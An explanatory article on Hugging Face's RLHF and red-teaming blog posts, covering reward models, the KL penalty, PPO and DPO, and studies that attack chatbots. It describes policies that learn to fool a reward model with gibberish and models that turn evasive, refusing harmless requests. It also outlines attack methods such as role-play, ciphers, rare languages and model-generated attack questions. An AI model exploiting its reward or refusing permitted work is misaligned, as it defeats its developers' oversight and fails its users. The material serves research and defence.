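# Hugging Face's Blog Explainers on RLHF and Red-Teaming (2022–2023)

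## Who wrote the two posts, and why

*Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models* are introductory posts that the AI company Hugging Face published on its blog in the winter of 2022–23. The RLHF post explains how developers train a chatbot to give answers that people like. The red-teaming post explains how testers provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour so that developers can correct it. Nathan Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla wrote the RLHF post, which Hugging Face dates to 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nazneen Rajani, Lambert and Lewis Tunstall wrote the red-teaming post early in 2023, almost certainly no earlier than February, because they mention Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine that month. The security analyst Daniel Pereira reprinted the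 whole red-teaming post a few months later in OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT*.

Both posts depend on a few terms. A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, and it writes by picking one piece after another. Developers first pretrain it by having it practise this prediction on an enormous amount of text. The pretrained model is fluent, but it may well answer a question with more questions, since one question often follows another on the web. Fine-tuning is further training with a narrower aim. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and changes so as to earn more next time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model in this way, with a reward based on people's judgements of its answers. The purpose is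 alignment, a loose word for getting an AI system to act as people want. People have long disputed whose wants should count and what "want" means here. The RLHF post, which four people wrote, uses the verb "align" near the top, where it mentions "complex human values", but doesn't define it.

ChatGPT made RLHF famous at a time when the best accounts of it were research papers. OpenAI had described the method in its work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and its competitors Anthropic and DeepMind had published on their own assistants. The reading list at the end of the RLHF post has about a dozen entries on language models alone. A newcomer who wanted to know how ChatGPT worked had no obvious place to start. Lambert and his co-authors joke about this gap by printing ChatGPT's own explanation of RLHF, which they say "doesn't quite cover everything", and then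 set out to explain the rest.

Nine days is quick for a technical explainer. It helped that two of the four writers had already been doing this kind of training outside Hugging Face before ChatGPT appeared.

### Hugging Face, H4 and CarperAI

Hugging Face runs a website, the Hub, where programmers share trained models and datasets, and it maintains free software for working with them. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reported more than 18 million users and 3 million models in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open methods, because a technique that anyone can run brings models and people to its site. An explainer that linked to an RLHF dataset on the Hub and to a library for training Hub models served that interest, though its authors may have had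 other motives too.

Lambert has since given a franker account of the team's motives in *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a reflection on his time at Hugging Face published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He recalls that an open reproduction of ChatGPT felt so urgent that data labellers' working conditions were not the main topic of discussion. The team asked its suppliers for labellers only in the United States, as damage control, and then lost many hours negotiating over whether it could publish data it had paid for. He also admits that the team still put capabilities ahead of safety in its releases. He is describing the models and datasets that followed the RLHF post, but the team probably had the same motive in December 2022, which was to let people outside the big laboratories do this research at all.

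Hugging Face's alignment team called itself H4. On the team's Hugging Face page, which Tunstall edited, its members describe themselves as "focused on aligning language models to be helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy". The first three adjectives are Anthropic's criteria for a good assistant, and the fourth is a pun on the company's name. The page lists no founding date for the team and neither blog post mentions H4, so it is unclear whether the team existed under that name when the RLHF post came out.

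People from Hugging Face and CarperAI wrote the RLHF post together, although its place on the Hugging Face blog makes it easy to cite as the work of one company. Castricato and Havrilla came from CarperAI, a laboratory inside EleutherAI, a collective of researchers who build open language models. TechTarget reported that EleutherAI had the support of Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. When CarperAI announced itself, before the two groups had written anything together, it promised an open model trained with RLHF to follow instructions and named Hugging Face among its partners.

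It is harder to establish how much of the text came from each side. In early 2024, at the start of the Interconnects podcast episode *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Lambert said he thought Castricato had provided most of the information in the post. A host has some reason to flatter a guest, but Lambert was giving away credit he could have kept, and a later exchange in the episode fits his remark. Lambert asked what it had been like at CarperAI when ChatGPT came out. Castricato answered that the first wave of attention came from bloggers, not from the large companies for which CarperAI had built its software. Lambert recognised himself in this and said that Castricato had probably been busy training big models while Lambert was asking him how RLHF worked for a blog post. Castricato remembered people wanting help with a model of 400 million parameters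 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while he was training one of 40 billion.

The text also shows some influence from CarperAI. The RLHF post lists implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) among its directions for future work and links to a talk on it at CarperAI. ILQL trains a model on a fixed set of scored text, without scoring new text at every step. Castricato later said in Interconnects that hardly anyone in the open-source world was using ILQL except through CarperAI's library. If all four authors had been from Hugging Face, they might well have left it out.

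Several of the authors have since changed jobs. In *trlX*, Castricato (2023) says he was at CarperAI, then at Stability AI as head of language models, and then at EleutherAI. Soon afterwards he was also founding a company, Synth Labs. Lambert left Hugging Face and writes *Interconnects*. Tunstall's Hugging Face profile still listed him at the company in June 2026.

### The code a reader could try

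The RLHF post is also a guide to software, though little was available in late 2022. OpenAI had released the first code for RLHF on language models in 2019, written for the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Lambert and colleagues list three libraries that grew out of it for another framework, PyTorch. All three could run Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that several laboratories had got to work on language models.

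TRL, von Werra's library, fine-tuned models from the Hugging Face ecosystem. TRLX was CarperAI's expanded version of TRL for larger models. The authors considered it ready for production use at around 33 billion parameters and expected future versions to reach 200 billion. RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, was closer to a researcher's toolkit. It offered four algorithms and, according to AllenAI's *RL4LMs*, more than 20 automatic measures of text quality that could serve as the reward. Its developers had tested it in over 2,000 experiments on seven tasks, including translation and summarisation. Three of the RLHF post's four authors were therefore recommending software they had written themselves. That isn't improper in such a small field, but a reader comparing the options would want to know it.

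Castricato described a messier history in Interconnects than the list suggests. He had experimented with PPO in 2021 and found nothing to build on. He said TRL was "an abandoned library that was very buggy", and Lambert agreed that Hugging Face was not maintaining it when CarperAI took it up. Castricato and Havrilla made their own copy of the code, called a fork, to add support for DeepSpeed, a package that spreads training over many processors. They planned to contribute the addition back to TRL, but decided that engineers at a company or laboratory would need something different. They eventually rewrote the whole library around the computing cluster that EleutherAI used, and CarperAI grew out of that project.

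No quarrel seems to have followed. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* thanks von Werra for TRL, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists him as a contributor to TRLX's code. The wording of the RLHF post is also consistent with Castricato's account. The post includes TRL among the "active" libraries but names only TRLX and RL4LMs as being under heavy development.

After ChatGPT arrived, the number of stars on TRLX (bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub) "exploded", Castricato told Interconnects. He admitted that the library hardly suited the people newly drawn to it. CarperAI had designed it for firms with perhaps a thousand graphics processors and their own engineers. At 70 to 100 billion parameters, a single PPO run typically occupied about a hundred of those processors and needed a great many tricks to keep it stable. The RLHF post had raised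 the prospect of 200 billion parameters, but that figure does not appear in later accounts. At the end of 2023 Castricato claimed support for models "up to and exceeding 70 billion parameters", and in the interview he spoke of tests at about 100 billion.

By 2026, TRL, which Castricato had found abandoned, was the only one of the three libraries still being developed. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to TRLX to 8 January 2024. PT-Edge, another software index, dates the last change to RL4LMs to 1 March 2024, though the last substantial update that AllenAI lists is from 23 November 2022, about two weeks before the RLHF post told readers to expect more features soon. On 31 March 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced the library's first version with a formal promise of stability. TRL then covered more than 75 training methods and had 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face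 does not include PPO, the algorithm for which von Werra built TRL, among the methods it names as the library's stable core.

### The readers they had in mind

Neither post opens by saying who it is for, but the choice of what to explain gives a fair idea. The second paragraph of the RLHF post mentions a loss function, next-token prediction and cross entropy without defining them, though few people who haven't trained a neural network would know these terms. The post does explain the terms of reinforcement learning, one by one. The "policy", which chooses actions, is the language model, and the possible actions are the tokens, or pieces of words, in its vocabulary, often about 50,000 of them. This suits readers who had worked with language models but never with reinforcement learning, which probably described most Hugging Face users at the time.

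They leave some explanations to other sources. They refer the reader to the "tons of guides" that already exist on how PPO works, to another blog post for the basics of pretraining, and to an explanation by John Schulman of OpenAI for how to estimate one of the quantities in the reward. A newcomer could use the text and its diagrams to follow the three training steps in outline, but not to write a working program.

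The post explains much of its material through diagrams, one of which wrongly suggests that two models each write an answer to the same prompt. Only one model writes, and the other assigns probabilities to what the first has written. The authors added a technical note to correct this. They also thank Igor Kotenkov for finding an error in the same part of the method, which had affected both the text and the diagram, and Robert Kirk for fixing factual errors about particular systems. The reading list now includes Meta's Llama 2, a model from 2023. Because of these revisions, the current page is weaker evidence of what practitioners believed in December 2022 than the original would be. Hugging Face followed the post with a public lecture on 13 December, four days after publication, and the authors appended a citation for use in academic papers, which suggests that they hoped to reach students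 and researchers as well as engineers.

The red-teaming post is easier to follow than the RLHF post. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall use no formulas and many examples, and they warn at the top that some of the examples may upset people. They still write for readers with a background in machine learning. They explain red-teaming by contrasting it with adversarial attacks (inputs that fool a model and may look like gibberish to a person), which they assume readers know better. They also use the abbreviation RLHF without spelling it out, at most a few months after the RLHF post explained the method from the beginning.

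Finding a model's failures takes imagination, many people and a lot of computing, and the three authors argue that small organisations could test their models before release only if others shared data and methods with them. They note that no open dataset existed of attempts to make a model write harmful code, such as a program for flooding a website with traffic. They ask researchers and Hugging Face's community of developers to join the work, and they list six people to contact: themselves, Tristan Thrush, Yacine Jernite (who had advised them on terminology) and Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders.

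## How the RLHF post explains the training process

In Hugging Face's RLHF post, Lambert and his co-authors divide the training of a chatbot into three steps. Developers pretrain a language model, train a reward model on people's judgements of its answers, and then fine-tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), made this recipe standard. It also describes three steps, but it starts with a model that is already pretrained, and its first step is supervised fine-tuning on answers that people have written. The post mentions this step only as an option.

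One reason to leave fine-tuning on human-written answers optional is that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did without it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They instead trained their model to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant, before starting reinforcement learning. The three steps in the post are roughly those the two laboratories shared.

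### Step one: a pretrained model

The first step trains a model on an enormous amount of text so that it can continue any text. Lambert and his co-authors admit that nobody knew which model made the best starting point. They want one that "responds well to diverse instructions", which a freshly pretrained model usually doesn't, so fine-tuning, which they treat as optional, matters more than they suggest. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for its human data, and its supervised training set covered about 13,000 prompts.

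The post wrongly says that OpenAI used "a smaller version of GPT-3" as the base of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the largest is the size of the full GPT-3. A few paragraphs later, the post itself lists OpenAI's language model at 175 billion parameters. The mistake may come from the paper's most striking result, that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

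### Step two: a reward model trained on rankings

In the second step, developers collect prompts and have the language model write several answers to each. People rank the answers, and developers train the reward model on these rankings. Given a new prompt and answer, the trained model returns one number that estimates how much people would like the answer.

Lambert and his co-authors explain that people are asked to rank answers rather than score them because their differing values make the scores "uncalibrated and noisy". One labeller may give an answer seven out of ten and another may give it five, even if both would rank it first. Rankings avoid that problem, but people still disagree about which answer is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A reward model trained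 on these rankings also reflects the disagreement. OpenAI's predicted its labellers' choices with 72% accuracy, which is about as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

The post says RLHF typically uses about 50,000 labelled preferences, which it describes as cheaper than human-written answers but still too expensive for most academic laboratories. That figure is low if it counts pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts, but their labellers ranked four to nine answers to each one. Four answers make six pairs, so the rankings contained at least roughly 200,000 pairs before the researchers dropped ties. The post's figure also soon became outdated. By early 2024, Lambert was telling Interconnects listeners that Meta had used about 1.5 million samples for Llama 2.

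The post doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a number. It says only that the different ranking methods "are normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". The missing mathematics is short, and Lambert derives it in *Lecture 2* of his later online course. It starts from a model of preferences that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength p, and people prefer answer i to answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the network's score. The probability then becomes

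σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If r_w is the score of the answer that people preferred and r_l the score of the one they rejected, training tries to minimise the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

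The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would have produced the same 73%, so a single score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero. They also found that the reward model overfitted (memorised its examples) if they shuffled all the pairs together, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch.

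The post's passage on Elo, the rating system that chess federations use, is the least reliable part of its account. It describes people comparing the outputs of two language models in "head-to-head matchups" and an Elo system then ranking the models and outputs. This would probably lead a reader to think, wrongly, that the laboratories gave every answer a rating and then trained on the ratings. OpenAI's paper describes no Elo step, and its reward model learned directly from pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues also trained their reward model on choices between two answers, and they used Elo scores to compare whole models after training.

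The confusion is understandable, because Elo and the pairwise loss use the same mathematics. A difference of 1 between Anthropic's reward scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points, and either gap means that the higher-scoring response should win 73% of the time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022), DeepMind's paper on the chatbot Sparrow, even calls its reward models "Bradley-Terry (Elo) models". So the post has the right family of formulas but adds a stage that these laboratories didn't need.

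Lambert and his co-authors also guess that a reward model needs about as much capacity as the model it evaluates. Their own example counts against this, since OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model. Ouyang and colleagues had found larger reward models unstable and expensive. Bai and colleagues' experiments give the guess some support, however, because larger reward models were harder to exploit.

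### Step three: fine-tuning with PPO

The third step starts with two copies of the language model. The policy will change during training, while the reference model stays frozen. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty for how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

r = r_θ − λ r_KL

Here r_θ is the reward model's score, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. r_KL estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For a single answer, the simplest estimate is the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A log-probability is the logarithm of the chance that a model would write exactly that answer, so values closer to zero mean more likely answers.

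Take two answers to the same prompt, with λ = 0.1:

| | Reward model's score | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | −20 | −35 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 1.6 | −22 | −25 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Answer A has the higher score, but the policy is about three million times as likely to write it as the reference model is. For answer B the ratio is only about 20, so B loses less to the KL penalty and ends up with the higher reward. This result depends on λ, the weight on the penalty. At 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, A would have the higher reward, 1.70 to B's 1.54.

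PPO then adjusts the policy so that answers with higher rewards than expected become more likely and the others less likely. The expected reward is estimated by another network, called a value function, which the post leaves out. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. A PPO run therefore involves four networks, which helps explain why Castricato's team needed so many processors.

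PPO also limits each update. In Ouyang and colleagues' settings, changing a token's probability by more than about 20% from its value when the policy generated the answer brought no further gain in the training objective. Unlike the KL penalty, which compares the policy with its starting point, this limit compares it with a very recent version of itself, so many small updates could still take the policy a long way.

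Without the penalty, Lambert and his co-authors warn, training can produce "gibberish" that "fools the reward model". The reward model was trained only on the kinds of answers that people ranked, so its scores for stranger text are little better than guesses, and some will be far too high. PPO samples a huge number of answers and reinforces whichever ones score well, so it is good at finding text that the reward model overrates. If a string of nonsense scores 5 and a sensible answer scores 2, PPO pushes the policy towards the nonsense. The reference model gives nonsense a tiny probability, so the penalty for producing it quickly becomes large.

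Bai and colleagues tested for a milder form of this problem. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each, then trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. The two models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that the first model's scores were higher, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Yet they set λ at 0.001 and thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their KL divergence was typically below 100, which kept the deduction below 0.1. The post is right about the danger, but it makes the penalty sound more essential than it was at Anthropic.

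Developers can then repeat steps two and three, with people ranking the new policy's answers. The post calls this an open research question that most papers had not yet discussed. Bai and colleagues had already done this roughly weekly for about five weeks. To check that the fresh data was better, not just more plentiful, they trained two models on equal amounts of data, one on early comparisons only and one on a mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

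### The corrections and what they missed

Igor Kotenkov corrected the post's explanation of the KL penalty, but the current text still contains a slip there. It says developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling from both models. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of the same course that the samples come only from the policy. The post's own technical note matches the lecture.

The post makes a second error about InstructGPT just after describing the KL penalty. OpenAI had noticed that RLHF made its models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension, and countered this by mixing ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates. Ouyang and colleagues drew the text for this at random from GPT-3's training data, but the post describes the additional gradients (the signals used to update a network) as coming "from the human annotation set". The source matters because the mixing was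 meant to preserve what the model had learned before any human annotation. Strengthening the KL penalty, even to a hundred times its usual weight, did not fully restore the test results.

Robert Kirk's factual fixes either missed both InstructGPT errors or came before them.

### What replaced PPO

Lambert and his co-authors expected other algorithms to compete with PPO. They called it "a relatively old algorithm" and pointed to the computation needed to run every new answer through a large reward model. They singled out ILQL, the offline method in CarperAI's library, as an alternative that avoids this computation.

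They predicted the right kind of method but named the wrong one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, learns from a fixed dataset as ILQL does, so the policy doesn't have to write anything during training. DPO also removes the separate reward model. It uses the pairwise loss from step two, but replaces each score with β times the gap between the answer's two log-probabilities, where β has much the same role as λ. With β = 0.1, the implied scores of answers A and B in the table would be 1.5 and 0.3. If people had preferred B, the loss would be −log σ(0.3 − 1.5), or about 1.46, and training would make B more likely relative to A.

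Castricato told Interconnects that ILQL lost because of timing. He thought it "would have been the DPO that everyone uses" if it had come out a week after ChatGPT. He also conceded that DPO is very simple, while ILQL is not and had some stability problems. Simplicity probably mattered more than timing. ILQL was already in an open library when ChatGPT appeared, and the RLHF post recommended it nine days later, so its timing was not bad. DPO also caught on slowly. In the same conversation, Lambert recalled that it took some months before Hugging Face's Zephyr, a chatbot trained with DPO, led people to use the method.

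PPO was unpleasant for anyone without a large budget. Castricato advised launching perhaps 300 runs, stopping 99% of them after the first few updates and hoping that one of the rest turned out well. DPO could run on the kind of graphics card that hobbyists already used for fine-tuning. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a talk that looks back on this period, Lambert (2026) estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost.

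### Training in 2025 and 2026

Practitioners now call everything after pretraining "post-training", and RLHF is one part of it. According to Lambert, DPO dominated open models in 2024, and in 2025 attention moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method keeps the loop of step three but replaces the reward model with a check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code, it runs tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its reasoning model R1. These training runs can be very large. Lambert's team spent about 28 days on 224 graphics processors training Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the model was still improving when they stopped.

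AI systems have also taken over some of the human work. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert dates the change to the arrival of models as good as GPT-4, since earlier ones were not reliable enough to produce training data. AI-generated text has largely replaced human-written answers in supervised fine-tuning. The change is less settled for ranking answers. AI now provides much of that feedback too, and academic studies find that it works about as well as human feedback, but Lambert still describes the overall picture as mixed.

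The KL penalty is also less widely used now. A test of correctness is much harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to its starting point. Lambert reports that the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left the penalty out. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and chose not to use it.

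Training also no longer follows a single sequence of steps. Lambert and Timbers (2026) write in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that developers began in 2026 to train many specialist models and merge them into one. The merging uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model grades them piece by piece. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to having a chess teacher grade each of a pupil's moves, and ordinary reinforcement learning to being told only who won.

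The post's outline still holds in 2026. Training still starts from a pretrained model, and reinforcement learning still updates the policy so that its answers earn higher rewards. Lambert's 2026 talk uses the same formulas for the reward model and the KL penalty, although it follows OpenAI in making supervised fine-tuning the first step. Developers now choose the source of the reward, the algorithm and the penalty to suit the task. Human preferences remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as the style of a chatbot's replies, but Lambert thinks work on these preferences is now changing "far more slowly" than the rest of the field.

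## What the red-teaming post teaches

Training on people's preferences makes harmful answers rarer, but some prompts still produce them. In the red-teaming post, which OODA Loop reprints in full, Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall argue that developers should search for those prompts. Language models leak personal information such as social security numbers and write misinformation and hateful text, and early versions of GPT-3 showed sexism and a bias against Muslims. Once developers know of a failure, they can steer the model away from it, for instance with GeDi, a method that uses a small model to guide a larger one's choice of words. Red-teaming finds the failures, and developers then generally train the model on the results to make it less harmful.

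The post defines red-teaming as "a form of evaluation that elicits model vulnerabilities" and traces the idea to military wargames. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to the 1960s at the latest, when the US military modelled the Soviet Union as a red team and itself as a blue one.

The post contrasts red-teaming with adversarial attacks, which can be as crude as putting a meaningless string of letters in front of a prompt. A red-team prompt reads like something a person would write, so ordinary users might run into the failures it exposes. This distinction has since weakened. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and related attacks, and some of those papers describe programs that repeatedly alter a prompt until the model fails, whether or not the result makes sense to a person.

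The post cites two Microsoft chatbots, Tay (2016) and Bing's Sydney, as examples of what happens without thorough red-teaming. They are better evidence that testing can miss serious failures, because Microsoft had tested both. The company withdrew Tay within 16 hours, after users provoked it into racist and sexual tweets. According to Microsoft's statement in the AI Incident Database, it had "stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions" but missed one kind of attack. More than 50 Microsoft experts also red-teamed Bing's chatbot in weekly rounds during development, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*.

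### Why not block every risky prompt?

Searching for failures is laborious, so the post describes an option that takes less work. Developers could train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to spot prompts that might lead to offensive text. The chatbot would answer those prompts with a stock reply.

Because most prompts are harmless, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless prompts than risky ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are risky, and the classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 950 risky prompts and 4,950 harmless ones, so about five in six stock replies would go to people who had asked for nothing wrong. A more cautious classifier would catch a few more risky prompts but annoy many more people.

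The red-teaming post calls such a model evasive and describes a tension between being helpful and being harmless. A chatbot that refuses everything is harmless but useless. This early worry was justified. Feffer and colleagues cite later research in which safety measures led a model to refuse to give information about buying a can of Coke.

### The six findings and where they came from

The post describes some attacks that can still work on a model with safety training. Testers can ask the model to play a malicious character, or to reply in computer code, which may expose biases that don't appear in its ordinary answers. The role-play example comes from the post's main source, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022). These Anthropic researchers had discovered role-play attacks in their own informal tests. They also published a dataset of 38,961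 attacks by other people, which by their account includes no role-play attacks.

The 324 people who made those attacks were crowdworkers in the United States, whom Anthropic paid to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn a worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. Anthropic used three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

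- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt;
- a model whose prompt contained 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers and showed the worker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The post credits its six findings to this Anthropic paper and one from DeepMind, but all six come from the Anthropic paper. Two of them are accurate. Prompting a model with the 14 examples of good behaviour did not make it harder to attack, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had worked well on a fixed set of test questions. People also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Agreement among four raters was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the highest figure under any way of counting was 0.55.

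According to the post, larger models were no harder to attack, except for those trained with RLHF. The RLHF trend may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the post implies. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The RLHF trend appears in a second measure, the preference model's harmlessness score, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on that kind of score. A policy can learn the errors of the reward model used to train it, as Bai and colleagues found when they checked one reward model against another.

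The post also suggests that models "may learn to be harmless by being evasive". Ganguli and colleagues saw this in the rejection-sampling models, where a preference model chooses among answers written by an existing language model. The evasiveness came from those choices, without further training of the language model.

The fifth finding, that "non-violent" harms had a higher success rate, seems to be a misreading of a label. Among the five most common kinds of attack, those labeled "non violent unethical behavior", which covers things like lying and cheating, had a relatively high success rate. Attacks aimed at hate speech, which isn't physically violent either, succeeded less often. Ganguli and colleagues also report that requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language.

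The post attributes repetitive prompts to crowdsourcing. Some workers did reuse one template with different words, but Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Paying by the hour might have reduced the repetition.

### One model testing another

The DeepMind paper *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), describes a way to red-team with far fewer crowdworkers. One language model writes test questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier flags the offensive answers. The researchers tried this on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They gave the tester model the opening of a list of questions and let it continue until they had 500,000 different ones. The chatbot answered 18,444 of these (3.7%) offensively. In 1,709 answers, it repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training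 data.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the tester for questions that drew offensive answers, with a KL penalty to stop it from settling on a single question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions worked. But 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because it was so effective to ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human attackers for an earlier dataset.

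Both papers describe models that are now several generations old, but researchers have continued to use their methods. In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) rebuilt DeepMind's process with smaller, publicly available models, which made it more accessible to the small organisations the post discusses. In the survey by Feffer and colleagues, 42 of the 104 papers combined human effort with AI, making this the most common approach. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI combined the two methods for its image generator DALL-E 3, with people writing the first attacks and GPT-4 producing many more like them.

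Anthropic's hopeful result about RLHF has only partly held up. Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to take more effort to break and more expertise to judge. But researchers kept finding new ways to break them, such as using ciphers or languages that are rare in the training data. Feffer and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported to developers remained.

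### Critical threat scenarios

Most of the tests in these two papers looked for bad text. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall wanted testers to look for more serious dangers, which they called critical threat scenarios. They gave three examples: a model that seeks power or resources, persuades people to harm themselves or others, or acts in the physical world, for instance by ordering chemicals online.

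The chemical example resembles a reported test of GPT-4. OpenAI had been recruiting outside experts to test the model since August 2022. One of them, the chemist Andrew White, got it to suggest a new and possibly harmful chemical and to find somewhere to buy it, according to the journalist Madhumita Murgia in a Financial Times podcast quoted by OODA Loop.

All three scenarios have counterparts in OpenAI's later testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised power-seeking and autonomous behaviour, natural sciences, and cybersecurity. The list of test areas that Ahmad and colleagues published in November 2024 includes purchases by models that can use tools, the planning of dangerous activities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's testers also apply a more exact criterion than the post's, considering whether a model meaningfully changes the risk by making a harmful task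 faster, cheaper or possible for someone with less expertise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic reasons similarly that one alarming answer isn't enough to cause real harm, so its biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours working out whether a model could help with the difficult steps.

Developers disagree about whether to track persuasion as a severe risk. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

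### Can testers simulate everything?

Just after these scenarios, the authors make their boldest claim, that the "only way" to know which dangerous abilities a model has is to simulate every scenario that could end badly and see what the model does. They reason that developers can't know these abilities in advance because nobody trains a model to have them.

Testers can't try every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and real conversations run to thousands. Testers have to take a sample, which can reveal failures but can't prove there are none. If 500,000 randomly chosen prompts all produce acceptable answers, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about six in a million, but a billion similar prompts could still produce up to 6,000 failures. The estimate also applies only to the kind of prompts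 sampled, and an attacker will look for a different kind. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if no test produces harm, there is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

Training data and a model's internal workings can also provide evidence. Perez and colleagues traced one of the chatbot's offensive jokes to the training data, where it appeared 546 times. That explained the failure, and deleting the joke before training the next model might prevent it from recurring. They also point out that a developer's own testers can examine a model's internal workings, which outsiders usually can't. This evidence wouldn't settle what a model can do, but it can direct testers to places where they wouldn't have thought to look.

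The post's next claim, that a model's safety is "tied to the strength of our red-teaming methods", also needs a small correction. Developers learn more about a model from better testing, but the model becomes safer only if they act on what they find.

### The datasets and the gaps

The post recommends three open datasets for readers who want to start red-teaming. Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains about 5,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, and DeepMind trained its classifier on it. Anthropic's dataset contains the 38,961 attacks described above. RealToxicityPrompts, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a weaker fit, since Ganguli and colleagues suspected that its fixed prompts were less adversarial than those of a live attacker.

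The post also lists work that nobody had done, beginning with an open dataset of attempts to get harmful code from a model. Anthropic's crowdworkers had made no such attempts, although the models were trained on Python programs. Meta helped fill this gap in December 2023 with CyberSecEval, an open set of tests that includes requests for help with cyberattacks.

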